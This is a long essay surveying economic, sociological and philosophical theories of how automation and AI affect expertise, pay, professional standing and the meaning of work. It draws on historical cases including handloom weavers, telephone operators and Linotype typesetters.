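To test the theory more widely, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on pay, so they used the rarity of the words in official descriptions of job tasks. They reasoned that someone writing for job-seekers would use a word like "conduit" only if explaining the idea without it would take much longer. They then compared the tasks listed for 303 US occupations in 1977 and 2018, using a language model to match tasks that differed only in wording. Among the changes, file clerks had stopped operating keypunches and started entering data into computers.

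Relative wages fell and employment rose in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones. The reverse happened in occupations that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones. The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which grew in occupations that gained tasks overall and shrank in those that lost them. A count of automated tasks alone would therefore leave much of the change in pay unexplained.

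Tasks can disappear for reasons other than computers, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Over the next four decades, expertise and wages fell in occupations where the calculation implied a loss of expertise and rose where it implied a gain. This is better evidence for the theory than the example of the two clerks, which could have been chosen because it fit the theory.

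The measure of expertise is crude. It puts dental assistants well above computer scientists, presumably because dentistry uses many rare words, and it scores executives low because their tasks have vague descriptions such as "improve efficiency". It still predicts pay across occupations. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher tended to pay about 18 per cent more in 1980 and 36 per cent more in 2018.

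Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment could also have fallen because accounting clerks became so productive that employers needed fewer of them, whether or not the work had become harder to enter. The figures also track occupations rather than individual workers, so the higher pay they show went to the clerks who remained, not to the bookkeepers who lost their jobs.

The theory does not cover prestige, but if prestige follows pay and education, accounting clerks should have gained standing and inventory clerks lost it. Numerical clerks rose in the Spanish surveys, which is weak evidence of the gain because the group normally includes bookkeepers. But Spanish wage rankings stayed stable, so if automation helped the clerks, it probably did not do so by raising their relative pay.

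In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI to have some of both effects. AI could dilute the value of many people's expertise while amplifying that of a few. It could also let people with suitable training and good tools do valuable work in medicine, law or software that is now closed to them. The second outcome would benefit the newcomers and their clients, but by the logic of the model it would reduce the pay of those who already hold these jobs.

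New kinds of work may offset some of the loss. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and three colleagues, who find that new work pays a premium because it demands expertise that few people yet have. Plants built during the Second World War, for instance, seem to have moved local workers into better-paid and more expert jobs. These findings give reason to doubt that automation lowers the value of expertise overall, though the new work may go to different people from those whose work is automated.

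### Abbott and Weeden: recognised claims

In Autor and Thompson's model, people enter an occupation as soon as they can do its remaining tasks, but in practice the law may prevent them. For example, many courts and public offices accept a translated birth certificate only if a sworn or certified translator has stamped it, even if a machine produced the whole translation.

Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) centres on jurisdiction, an occupation's recognised claim to be the one that does a particular kind of work. Occupations press these claims before the law, in public opinion and in the workplace. Because they compete, one occupation's gain is often another's loss. New technology can open up work for several occupations to compete over, or weaken an occupation's claim to work it already holds.

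Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. A doctor classifies the complaint, reasons about what it implies and prescribes a treatment. Inference matters most when the case is not obvious, and in those cases the profession's abstract knowledge justifies its claim to the work. If the reasoning becomes too routine, outsiders can argue that someone cheaper should do the work. If it is so obscure that nobody can see how it leads to results, the public may stop believing in it.

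An occupation may stop doing a task but keep control of it. Abbott describes settlements in which one occupation works under another, or in which a profession lets others do the work but remains the authority on how to do it. AI could take the subordinate role, with a lawyer or doctor signing for its output. The profession's standing might then survive, or even rise, although its members do less of the reasoning. That standing would be at risk if a rival, such as a software company or a neighbouring occupation, persuaded clients and legislators that the signature adds nothing.

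A professional's standing among colleagues can also differ from their standing with the public. Abbott argued in 1981 that professionals most admire colleagues whose work is purely professional, such as the consultant who sees only cases that others have already sorted. He thought the public was more impressed by those who deal directly with human disorder. If AI takes over the abstract reasoning and leaves people the direct work with patients and clients, a profession's elite could lose more standing among colleagues than its front-line members lose with the public.

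Occupational closure means rules that limit who may do a kind of work. In *Why Do Some Occupations Pay More than Others?* (2002), Kim Weeden studied how five forms of closure relate to pay: licences, educational credentials, voluntary certification, professional associations and unions. These can raise pay by keeping people out, steering clients towards members, or convincing clients that members do better work. Comparing several hundred US occupations, Weeden found that closure generally went with higher pay, even after allowing for differences in skill.

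The closure account therefore predicts that when machines take over the expert tasks of two similar occupations, one licensed and one not, the licensed one will keep its pay and standing for longer. If both occupations lost pay and standing equally, closure would add nothing to Autor and Thompson's theory. This is hard to test because licensed occupations usually differ from unlicensed ones in other ways. Mistakes in licensed work tend to be dangerous, and employers may automate such work more slowly whether or not it requires a licence.

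Occupational closure, which restricts work to an occupation's recognized members, protects their claim to the work but not necessarily the experience of doing it. For example, a sworn translator who spends the day certifying machine translations no longer practices most of the craft of translation, even though only sworn translators may certify them.

### Gans: replaceable but employed

The theories so far all assume that the machine does some of the work, or at least helps a rival claim it. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) asks whether a machine can reduce the meaning of work before it replaces anyone. In his model, workers value producing something useful and the difference that their own performance makes. A machine that could do the task reduces that difference even if nobody uses it, though the work remains just as useful.

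The difference depends on what would have happened without the worker. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) calls this the perceived fallback, after Gans's own term. Before the machine, the fallback might be a worse process, a mediocre colleague or no one at all. A simplified version of the idea, in notation chosen here for clarity, is:

meaning = *a* × *v* + *b* × (*v* − *f*)

Here *v* is the value of the output, *f* is the fallback, *a* is how much the worker cares about usefulness and *b* is how much the worker cares about making a difference.

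Suppose a translator produces work worth $300 a day, and without her the client would get work worth $100. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the meaning of the job is worth 0.1 × 300 + 0.2 × (300 − 100), or $70 a day, to her. If she would want $200 a day for a job with no meaning, she will do this one for $130.

Now someone invents a machine whose translations are worth $280 a day. The fallback rises to $280, and the meaning falls to 0.1 × 300 + 0.2 × 20, or $34. She translates exactly as well as before, but now needs $166 to stay. If the machine costs $120 a day to run, the employer faces these choices:

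| Per day | Translator, before the invention | Translator, after the invention | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of output | $300 | $300 | $280 |
| Wage or running cost | $130 | $166 | $120 |
| Left for the employer | $170 | $134 | $160 |

The machine is less profitable for the employer than the original job, which left $170, but more profitable than the job that remains after the invention. Gans's result on adoption is that a machine can displace work it could not otherwise have displaced, because its existence makes the work less meaningful. If the machine cost $150 to run, the employer would keep the translator but pay $36 a day more for the same output, a real loss even though the machine stood idle.

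Those numbers assume that wages adjust. Under an existing contract, the worker bears some or all of the loss. If the translator's contract pays $150, she earns $20 more than she needed to take the job, a surplus that economists call a rent. The invention eliminates that rent, and the employer has to add $16 to keep her. If the contract pays $170, she bears the whole $36 loss and stays.

A developer who sells access to the machine can profit from the damage, even though the invention lowers welfare. After the invention, the machine is worth $160 a day to the employer and the translator $134, so the developer can charge up to $26 a day. But the machine is worth $10 a day less to the employer than the translator was before the invention. At that price, the employer ends up $36 a day worse off than before and the developer at most $26 better off, so together they lose at least $10 a day.

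The developer can charge for the lost meaning only where wages rise in response to it. If the translator's pay would have stayed the same, employing a human costs no more than before, so the developer can't charge more for the machine. At firms that never adopt the machine, the lost meaning is an externality, a harm that the inventor causes but does not pay for, whoever the inventor is.

Gans also finds that this incentive encourages developers to automate tasks that lose meaning once a machine can do them. A developer choosing between two tasks may therefore pick the one that workers find more meaningful and do for less pay, though not always. In the example, a meaningless job with the same output would pay $200 and leave the employer $100, so the developer could charge $60 for replacing it, more than twice what it could charge for replacing the translator's job.

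The revised paper differs in emphasis from the July 2026 version. In the earlier abstract, the developer publicly demonstrates the machine before licensing it, and Gans distinguishes the machine's quality from its public salience, which weakens human work without improving output. According to SmarterArticles, every impressive demonstration in that version brought the developer a private return in this way. In the revised abstract, Gans makes no separate claim about publicity and attributes the loss to the capability itself.

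Losing an illusion may not be a harm. According to SmarterArticles, Gans acknowledges that his measure of welfare counts meaning even when it rests on beliefs that a truthful demonstration would dispel. If a translator thought that nobody else could do her job and finds out otherwise, some people would say that she has learned something and that the developer owes her nothing for it.

A more serious difficulty is that other people could already replace most workers. Nurses know the hospital would hire another nurse if they resigned, yet many find the work deeply meaningful. In the simplified formula, only the value of the fallback matters, so a competent colleague should take away as much of that meaning as an equally good machine. If workers mind the machine but not the colleague, something other than the difference they make must be troubling them, perhaps the thought that their skill is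 not so special to humans after all.

Gans's theory is hard to test using pay alone. It predicts that employers must pay more to fill a job when the work loses meaning, yet subtitle translators' rates fell sharply while their work became duller. This does not contradict the theory, because machine drafts also let less skilled people take the work, which lowers pay according to Autor and Thompson's theory. A proper test would keep the task and the pool of workers the same and change only whether a machine could do the job. Gans's theory would fail if workers then reported no loss of meaning and asked for no more money.

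### Achievement and practice

Susskind points out in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) that people use the word "meaning" loosely. Gans treats meaning as something a worker would trade for money. Philosophers have tried to say what it consists of, and one of their proposals is achievement.

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021) that achievement is a key part of meaningful work. On their account, how much someone achieves depends on the value of the result, the person's contribution to it, the effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. If a machine does the difficult part, the result may be as good as ever, but the person's contribution and effort shrink. Danaher and Nyholm use the term "achievement gap" for cases where an automated system produces something good and nobody clearly deserves the credit. It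 is the counterpart of the better-known responsibility gap, in which an autonomous system does harm and nobody is clearly to blame.

Čermoch's post-editing plausibly fits the theory. The viewer may get an acceptable joke in Czech, but Čermoch did not come up with it. The theory would apply less clearly to a translator who uses the time saved on easy sentences to work harder on the puns.

The philosopher Lucas Scripter replies that the thesis has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, that automation sometimes takes achievements away, is hard to deny. The strong version, that it leaves workers with less achievement overall, is a much larger claim, since more people may come to share in a result, or a worker may swap one achievement for another. The Swedish miners' move to the control room could be an example of such a swap. Scripter also draws attention to autonomy gaps. A worker who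 has to follow a machine's suggestions may suffer mainly from the loss of control rather than the loss of credit, and this may need a different remedy.

The strong thesis would fail if workers in automated jobs generally found new difficulties worth mastering. Whether they do is partly a question of fact, which philosophers cannot settle by analysing concepts. New skills also take time to learn, so a translator of 55 may reasonably feel that starting on one now is a poor exchange for thirty years of practice.

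*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) considers the difficulties of a transitional era and the common response that people can find achievement and the other goods of work outside their jobs, often in better activities. This response is more convincing for someone with money and free time than for an interpreter whose workload has grown. It also concerns meaning in general and offers little to people whose identity comes from their occupation.

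A rival view holds that work gets its meaning from taking part in a practice, a term from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) that later philosophers have applied to work. A practice is a cooperative activity, such as chess, farming or medicine, with its own standards of excellence. It has internal goods, which people can get only by doing the activity well, and external goods, such as money and prestige, which they could also get in other ways. In MacIntyre's example, a child who plays chess only to win sweets has every reason to cheat, but once the child values the skill and imagination that chess calls for, cheating defeats the purpose of playing.

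On this view, the meaning and prestige of work can easily change independently. An occupation could lose its standing but keep its internal goods, or become famous and well paid while its standards decay. Automation harms a practice when employers reorganise the work so that nobody has time to meet its standards, or when beginners no longer get the simple tasks that would have taught them those standards. The mere existence of a machine does no direct harm. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and people still devote their lives to the game.

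But chess is a weak analogy for most jobs. Hardly anyone needs the moves of a chess game for anything else, whereas a client needs the translated contract. If a machine can provide it, the translator may still enjoy translating but find nobody who will pay for it. The practice view explains why some translators put effort into creative choices when post-editing, but it is less useful for explaining how they could earn a living that way.

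### Where the predictions differ

The theories differ most clearly about what happens when a machine takes an occupation's easy tasks, when it takes the hard ones, and when it could do the work but nobody uses it. Some entries below are inferences, since no theorist addressed all three cases.

| Theory | Machine takes the easy tasks | Machine takes the hard tasks | Machine exists but nobody uses it |
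|---|---|---|---|
| Braverman | Skill and pay fall if managers also take over the planning | Skill, discretion and pay fall | Skill stays the same |
| Autor and Thompson | Pay rises and fewer people qualify | Pay falls and more people enter | No change |
| Abbott and Weeden | Standing holds, and may rise if the occupation supervises the machine | Standing and pay hold while the claim or licence survives | Standing falls only if a rival uses the machine to contest the claim |
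| Gans | Little loss of meaning, since others could already do these tasks | Large loss of meaning | Meaning falls, and pay rises where wages adjust |
| Danaher and Nyholm | Little loss of achievement | Achievement falls unless new challenges replace the old | No loss |
| Practice view | Little loss, unless beginners learned on these tasks | Meaning falls if workers can no longer exercise judgement | No direct loss |

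Many of these predictions can be true of the same occupation because they concern different things. For example, a licence could protect a translator's income while machine drafts take the achievement out of the work. The theories contradict each other on fewer points. When machines take over the hard tasks of a licensed occupation, Autor and Thompson's model implies that pay will fall, while Weeden's account implies that it will hold. When a machine could do the work but isn't used, Gans expects the work to lose some of its meaning, while the practice view gives no reason to expect this.

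## What historical records show about deskilling

Nobody asked the public to rate occupations before the 1920s, so historians of earlier machines have to infer an occupation's prestige from wages, job titles, marriage registers and newspapers. But they can study machines that finished spreading long ago and, in a few cases, follow the workers for years afterwards.

### Handloom weavers and hand spinners

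The English handloom weaver is the usual example of a worker ruined by a machine. The economic historian Robert Allen reconstructed the costs and earnings of cotton weaving in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2018). In his account, machines first made weavers prosperous and later made them poor. Factories began to spin large amounts of cotton in the 1780s. Yarn became cheap, but people still wove it by hand, so demand for weavers soared and their earnings rose. These high earnings increased the reward for inventing a power loom. Allen modelled the cost of weaving by hand and by power, and concluded that mill owners could profitably use cruder power looms than if weavers' earnings had stayed low.

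In *The Age of Revolution* (1962), Eric Hobsbawm puts the average weekly wage of a handloom weaver in Bolton, near Manchester, at 33 shillings in 1795, 14 shillings in 1815 and five and a half shillings in 1829–34. More than two thirds of that fall had happened by 1815. By the estimates historians usually cite, Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and roughly 200,000 people weaving cotton by hand, so power looms can't have replaced many handloom weavers by then.

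A more likely cause of the early fall is that plain cotton weaving was easy to learn. Duncan Bythell argued in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969) that the good years had drawn in so many newcomers that the trade became overcrowded. The power loom later displaced most of the handloom weavers. Their number in cotton fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to about 43,000 in 1850, when there were about 250,000 power looms.

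This sequence fits Autor and Thompson's theory, in which pay depends on how many people can do the work. The weavers are a less exact precedent for law or medicine than their fame suggests, because few people can enter those occupations after a few weeks of practice. Subtitling is a closer precedent, because post-editing let less skilled people enter the occupation.

Wage figures from the 1830s cover only the handloom weavers who stayed in the trade. If the young and adaptable left first, average pay fell partly because of who remained. Weavers of fancy cloth, which early power looms could not make, stayed longer, which would have raised the average. Some of those who left may have ended up better off, but a series of weavers' wages does not include their later earnings.

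Weavers lost more than pay. E. P. Thompson argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that they had valued working at home and setting their own hours, and that many hated the discipline of the mill. He drew on songs, pamphlets and testimony to parliamentary inquiries, which are about the best available evidence of the weavers' occupational identity, though people with a grievance were probably more likely to testify or write.

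The new work also took skill, but mostly different people acquired it. James Bessen's *Learning by Doing* (2015) describes how the young women who tended power looms in the mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, needed months of practice to become efficient. Their pay took decades to rise much. A historian who compared only the start and end of the century might conclude that weaving had declined and recovered, and miss the change in who did the work.

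Hand spinning employed far more people than handloom weaving, though its loss is less famous. In *Technological Unemployment in the British Industrial Revolution*, Benjamin Schneider estimates that spinning occupied up to 8 per cent of the British population around 1770, nearly all of them women and children working at home. Spinning machines had begun to put them out of work by the 1780s, and the unemployment lasted into the 1830s. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Jane Humphries and Schneider found that spinners earned little even before the machines arrived. Spinners therefore probably had little prestige to lose, but their families lost an income that many of them needed. Parish clerks and census takers often recorded no occupation for married women, so studies based on job titles mostly miss what happened to them.

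### English job titles, 1550–1850

*Human Capital Formation from Occupations* (2017), by Alexandra de Pleijt and Jacob Weisdorf, graded the job titles of more than 30,000 English men who worked between 1550 and 1850 by the skill each title normally implies. The share of unskilled men rose from 20 per cent in the late sixteenth century to nearly 40 per cent in the early nineteenth. Most of this increase was matched by a fall in the share of semi-skilled manual workers. Highly skilled workmen, such as those who built and installed machines, became slightly more common.

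The pattern resembles the deskilling Braverman described, but machines can explain only part of it. The first water-powered cotton mills date from the 1770s, more than two thirds of the way through the period. The unskilled share also grew in farming, where large farms were absorbing small ones. If one farmer took over the land of nine neighbours and hired them as labourers, all nine would be counted as unskilled without any new machine being introduced. In industry, de Pleijt and Weisdorf attribute the change to the move from workshops to factories, which involved closer supervision and narrower jobs as well as new equipment.

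Grading by title also hides jobs that became simpler or worse paid under the same name, including some of the worst cases. A title gets the same grade in every century, so a Bolton man who called himself a weaver in both 1795 and 1830 shows no change in grade, although his wage had fallen by five sixths. The study measures how many people held each kind of job, which is only one of the two changes that Spenner distinguished.

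### The same goods by hand and by machine

American officials collected better evidence on that point in the 1890s. The US Department of Labor sent agents to find out how workers made the same article by hand and by machine. For each of more than 600 products, the agents listed every operation in order, with the workers who did it, the time it took, their pay and any source of power. The report, *Hand and Machine Labor*, appeared in 1899. Two of its comparisons show how far the division of labour went:

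| | Ten ploughs, by hand | Ten ploughs, by machine | 100 pairs of cheap boots, by hand | 100 pairs of cheap boots, by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2 | 52 | 2 | 113 |
| Separate operations | 11 | 97 | 83 | 122 |
| Hours of labour | 1,180 | 37 | 1,436 | 154 |
| Labour cost | $54.46 | $7.90 | $408.50 | $35.40 |
| Labour cost per hour | 5 cents | 21 cents | 28 cents | 23 cents |

The two men who made boots by hand each knew most of a trade, while a typical factory worker did about one operation. Yet the cost of an hour's labour fell for boots and rose for ploughs, so a single example from this report could support the claim that mechanisation lowered pay or the claim that it raised it. Many of the hand figures are also decades older than the machine figures, and wages in general had changed in the meantime.

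Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode turned the whole report into a dataset. In *Mechanization Takes Command?* (2022), they found that factories used steam or water power in about half of their operations. Power accounted for only a quarter to a third of the factories' speed advantage, and much of the rest came from dividing the work more finely and producing in larger volumes. Their later paper *De-skilling* finds that factories replaced craftsmen with less skilled operatives, and that both the machines and the division of labour contributed to the change.

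This is stronger evidence of deskilling than job titles, because the product stays the same. It also supports Braverman's view that employers' decisions about organising work cause much of the deskilling that people blame on machines. A factory could have split bootmaking into a hundred steps without steam, and some did so before they had it. But factories also created work that the hand shop had not needed, such as tending engines, repairing machines and supervising. Comparing the bootmaker only with the pegging machine operative leaves out the mechanic, whose job may have been more skilled than either of theirs.

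The agents recorded operations but did not track careers, so the report does not show whether the two bootmakers retired, opened a repair shop or took jobs in the factory.

### Telephone operators

James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross followed individual workers in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), a study of American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. In the early twentieth century, this was one of the most common jobs for young women, and telephone companies mostly hired white women born in the United States. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the national network, which let callers dial for themselves.

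Cities made the change at different times, often overnight, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare those that had already switched with those that had not. After a city switched, its number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. But young women who reached working age afterwards were about as likely to have a job as before. More of them became typists and secretaries, or worked in restaurants and other services. Some of these jobs paid about as well as switchboard work, and others paid less.

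Women who were already operators when their exchange went over to dialling did worse. Ten years later, they were more likely to have stopped working than operators in cities that still had manual switchboards, and those who did work were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross made this comparison because many operators would have left within ten years anyway. They traced the women through family trees that people had compiled for genealogy websites, because most women changed their surname on marriage and ordinary methods of matching census records don't work for them.

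A study of the whole labour market could easily have missed the operators' losses. Suppose 4 out of every 100 young working women in a city are operators, and losing the job costs each of them a quarter of her earnings. Average earnings among the hundred fall by only 1 per cent. The next generation, choosing between office and restaurant work, never had a switchboard job to lose. Both findings are true, and which matters more depends on whether the question is about the economy or about a 28-year-old woman who has spent eight years at the switchboard.

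Census records list the occupations these women entered but not what they thought of them. An operator who became a typist for the same pay may have felt promoted or may have missed her old work. The study is strong evidence that automation can harm incumbents and spare newcomers. It also gives reason to expect that incumbents would be the ones to lose an occupational identity, since newcomers had not yet formed one.

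### Rank by schooling

An occupation's pay can fall without its rank falling, especially if other occupations are doing badly too. In *Occupational Percentile Rank* (2023), Xi Song and Yu Xie developed a way to trace the rank of American occupations from 1850 to 2018. For each period, they order occupations by their workers' education and then calculate where each stands in the whole workforce.

In a workforce of 100 people, 40 farm labourers have the least schooling, 20 weavers have more, and 40 others have the most. The weavers' percentile is calculated by adding half of their own group to the 40 labourers below them, which gives 50. If farming shrinks to 10 people and the best-educated group grows to 70, the weavers' percentile falls to 10 + 10, or 20. It falls because fewer workers have less schooling than the weavers, whose own schooling is unchanged and whose work may be the same.

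An occupation can lose rank in this way even if its work is not mechanized or its members are getting richer. The scale is therefore useful for asking whether an occupation kept its place while the economy changed around it. It would not have registered the handloom weavers' collapse, because weavers who could read could still do so after their wages fell. The measure is also coarse for the nineteenth century. The US census did not ask about years of schooling until 1940, so for earlier periods researchers have to rely mainly on literacy.

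### Rank by marriage

People tend to marry into families of similar standing, and English marriage registers have usually recorded the occupations of the groom and both fathers since 1837. *The Mismeasure of Man* (Clark, Cummins and Curtis, 2022) uses 1.6 million marriages from these registers to score 442 occupations. An algorithm gives two occupations similar scores if men in one often have fathers or fathers-in-law in the other. The paper also builds a second index from wealth at death, literacy and schooling, without using who married whom. Both indexes run from 0 to 100.

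| Occupation | Wealth and education | Marriage records |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaver | 12.6 | 34.3 |
| Weaver (other or unspecified) | 22.1 | 36.3 |
| Framework knitter | 21.1 | 9.0 |
| Labourer | 23.9 | 19.8 |
| Printer | 40.4 | 44.0 |
| Compositor | 46.3 | 44.8 |
| Bookkeeper | 42.1 | 47.9 |
| Commercial clerk | 47.0 | 52.7 |

Clerks and compositors (typesetters) rank well above labourers on both indices, partly because of literacy. About 92 per cent of grooms in either occupation could sign the marriage register between 1837 and 1879, compared with 33 per cent of handloom weavers. The published version of the research, *Three new occupational status indices for England and Wales, 1800–1939*, gives a formula in which that difference alone is worth 12 points.

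Handloom weavers rank far below labourers by wealth and education, but by marriage they rank well above labourers and almost level with other weavers. Perhaps neighbours went on treating a weaver as a respectable craftsman after the trade had stopped supporting him. If so, prestige does not always fall when pay does.

Geography could also produce this result. Framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated machines, have a marriage score of only 9.0, and coal miners have 0.4. Many of them lived in villages where most families did the same work, which limited whom their children met, whereas weavers in a Lancashire town had spinners, mechanics and shopkeepers for neighbours. HISCAM's creators insist that their older set of scores, which uses the same method, measures social distance and not prestige. *Three new occupational status indices* disputes this because its marriage scores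 and its wealth-and-education scores have a correlation of 0.86. That is good evidence about occupations in general, but the scores for any one occupation could still be badly wrong, and the handloom weavers' two scores are 22 points apart.

The dates of the data are a bigger obstacle. Each occupation has a single score for the whole period, so the scores cannot show an occupation rising or falling. Handloom weavers had already lost most of their pay by the time the marriage records begin in 1837 and the wealth records in 1858, and nobody has comparable scores for the weavers of 1795. None of the handloom weavers in the wealth data left an estate large enough to need probate, the legal process for proving a will.

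The registers contain more than 2,000 descriptions of clerks, which the researchers sorted into six groups. One of them is clergymen, whose legal title is "clerk in holy orders". If typewriters and filing systems lowered the standing of junior office clerks while senior ones rose, the commercial clerk's score of 52.7 would average the two and obscure both changes.

The registers could support a better test. They give the groom's occupation for about 451,000 marriages from 1837–59 and 285,000 from 1880–99, which should be enough to score printers and clerks separately in each period. If a trade's score fell after a new machine arrived, relative to similar trades with no such machine, that would be fairly direct evidence of lost standing.

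Clark and colleagues also estimate that, after correcting for measurement error, the status of English fathers and sons had a correlation of about 0.9 for marriages from 1837 until 1980. Sons therefore seldom moved to occupations of very different rank. But families could still have lost status through mechanisation, because the estimate uses one fixed score for each occupation. A weaver's son who became a weaver is recorded as having the same status as his father, however far the trade had sunk in between.

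### What people wrote about machines

Printed texts have the advantage of covering the period continuously. For *Analysing the language of mechanisation in nineteenth-century British newspapers*, McGillivray, Pedrazzini and colleagues used 4.6 billion words published between 1801 and 1920. They trained a word embedding for each decade, the technique Jiang applied to American texts, and tracked how closely each word's use matched its use in the 1910s. The use of "train" changed abruptly after the 1830s and that of "railway" after the 1860s, while the use of "machine" and "trade" changed gradually.

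The gradual change in "trade" is consistent with a history in which handwork and machinery existed side by side for decades, but it is not evidence about respect, because the word has too many meanings and a shift in its use might reflect commerce more than craft. It would be more informative to take Jiang's next step and measure whether "weaver" or "compositor" moved closer to words such as "lowly" from one decade to the next. Researchers would have to watch for errors in the digitised text. Before the team corrected for them, nearly all of the words closest to "machine" in the 1860s were misreadings of "machine".

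Shiller (2019) is an economist who studies how popular stories spread and influence behaviour. In *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*, he draws on historical texts to argue that for two centuries people have feared demeaning work as well as unemployment, and have worried about monotony, lost independence and the meaning of their lives. One of his earliest examples is an American farmer's account, which a Connecticut newspaper printed in 1785, of the pleasure of ploughing straight furrows on his own land while his wife sat knitting nearby. The farmer had thought of selling the farm because the work was repetitive, but decided that without it he would have no place in the world.

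That farmer doesn't mention a machine, and Shiller points out that worries about meaningless work are older than labour-saving machinery. Chain stores have provoked similar complaints. This weakens the case for blaming any particular machine when people say their work has become empty, but it doesn't make the complaint less sincere.

Shiller also searched Google's database of digitised books and found that the phrase "technological unemployment" spread rapidly in the 1920s and 1930s, and that "automation" became a popular worry in the 1960s. Such counts measure attention, which can be a poor guide to harm. Handloom weavers and hand spinners were ruined before either term was in common use. American unemployment fell for most of the 1960s, while books about automation sold well.

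Most of the writers Shiller cites were also describing other people's jobs. Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of his day, wrote in 1890 that monotonous work did little harm unless life outside it was monotonous too, and that life in factory towns kept workers' minds active. By the mid-1960s, writers were also making forecasts about jobs like their own. Herbert Simon, a professor and a pioneer of AI, thought that machines might one day do the whole job of a physician, a company president or a college professor.

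## Printers from the Linotype to computer typesetting

Printers faced new typesetting technology twice, about eighty years apart. The Linotype spread in the 1890s and left most American typesetters with shorter hours and a stronger union. Computer typesetting spread in the 1970s and ended typesetting as a separate trade at newspapers. The craft, its union and some of the employers were the same both times, so this comparison has fewer confounding differences than most historical comparisons.

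### What the Linotype replaced

A hand compositor stood at a tray of small metal letters, each a mirror image of the printed one. He picked them out one at a time, lined them up in a holder called a composing stick, and adjusted the spaces so that every line filled the column exactly. After printing, he sorted every letter back into the tray. Presses became extremely fast during the nineteenth century, but typesetting remained slow (Library of Congress, 2022). In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, the economist George Barnett (1926) doubted that any other handicraft the size of typesetting had changed so little in four hundred years.

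Fast compositors could become minor celebrities. Newspaper typesetters raced each other, and when Alex Duguid took the record in 1886, his colleagues gave him a banquet at Cincinnati's Grand Hotel, according to The Public Domain Review's *Twilight of the Velocipede*.

In the same year, a New York daily began using the Linotype. The operator typed at a keyboard, and each key released a small brass mould. The machine lined up the moulds and cast a whole line of text in hot metal. Afterwards the metal went back into the melting pot, so nobody had to sort letters. Printers measured output in ems, an em being a square of type. A Linotype operator could set 4,000 to 6,000 ems an hour, while a hand compositor averaged 1,000 at most.

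The Linotype removed the need to sort used type, which had held back earlier typesetting machines in London. History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded* reports that those machines set type three times as fast as a very quick compositor, but saved money only if cheap young workers or women did the sorting. The London Society of Compositors refused to allow this, and London printers rarely used the machines, though a number of newspapers did in the provinces, where the union was weaker.

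### How the union claimed the machine

Fewer than 100 typesetting machines were running in the United States and Canada in 1888, when the International Typographical Union (ITU) decided to accept them. Its convention that year recommended that local unions get their own members to run the machines, for pay equal to a hand compositor's. The next year it ruled that only trained printers could operate a typesetting machine in any local. The union's president later advised members against trying to keep machines out by working for less. He said hand compositors would have to accept pay cuts of 40 to 60 per cent to compete, and that almost any unskilled job would give them a better living.

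Claiming the jobs was useless unless printers could do them, so local unions negotiated "learners' scales", which set lower pay for the weeks when a compositor was still slow on the keyboard. Some of the larger locals bought or rented machines for members to practise on. In most places, employers agreed to keep their existing compositors and train them as operators.

The union also kept apprentices away from the machines. Apprentices had always been free to do any job in a printing office, but they learned the keyboard faster than middle-aged compositors, who had to master it or leave the trade. For most of the 1890s, union rules gave apprentices almost no time on the Linotype, and until 1903 employers could not use what apprentices set. The policy protected existing workers at the expense of new ones. The reverse later happened among telephone operators, who had no such protection.

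Finally, the union demanded an eight-hour day for operators, arguing that the machine was more exhausting than hand work. Publishers agreed fairly easily because they needed most of their typesetters in the last hours before the paper went to press, and the machine had made typesetting so cheap that they could afford a large crew for a short day. By 1904, between 80 and 90 per cent of union operators probably worked 48 hours a week or less, while hand compositors on newspapers had usually worked at least ten hours a day.

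Barnett lists union rates for the ten largest American cities. The table below converts some of them into weekly pay for day work, assuming that a hand compositor set 1,000 ems an hour for six ten-hour days.

| City | Hand compositor, 1891 (60 hours) | Linotype operator, 1904 | Operator's weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $24.00 | $24.00 | 48 |
| Chicago | $24.60 | $24.00 | 48 |
| Philadelphia | $24.00 | $20.00 | 48 |
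| Boston | $22.80 | $22.36 | 42 |
| San Francisco | $27.00 | $27.00 | 45 |

Most operators benefited mainly through shorter hours. A New York printer earned the same $24 for twelve fewer hours. Barnett puts the average rise in hourly pay at about 20 per cent, though his figures for the ten cities average nearer to 25. The table probably understates the improvement, since 1,000 ems an hour was a good speed to keep up all day and many operators earned more than the union minimum. Philadelphia was the exception, as hourly pay hardly rose there and the weekly wage fell.

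But operators had to work faster. They agreed that the work tired them more than hand composition, and the union tried several times to stop employers from setting quotas, with little success. Seventeen years after Duguid's banquet had honoured such speed, the union's rules forbade members to enter speed contests, in case employers took a champion's output for a normal day's work.

### Who lost work

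Barnett estimated that Linotypes could have replaced 36,000 hand compositors by 1904. About 7,500 machines were in use, each doing the work of four people, which gives 30,000. Many machines ran for more than one shift, which raises the figure to 45,000, and the shorter working day lowers it to 36,000.

Far fewer printers lost their jobs. At 15 New York offices that had installed 293 Linotypes by 1895, the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968, a loss of 544, or fewer than two for each machine. Many hand compositors had become Linotype operators. After about 1897, cheap typesetting led to larger newspapers and many more books, and this created more work than the machines had saved. Printers and publishers generally believed that newspapers that had mechanised around 1895 employed as many printers in 1900 as before.

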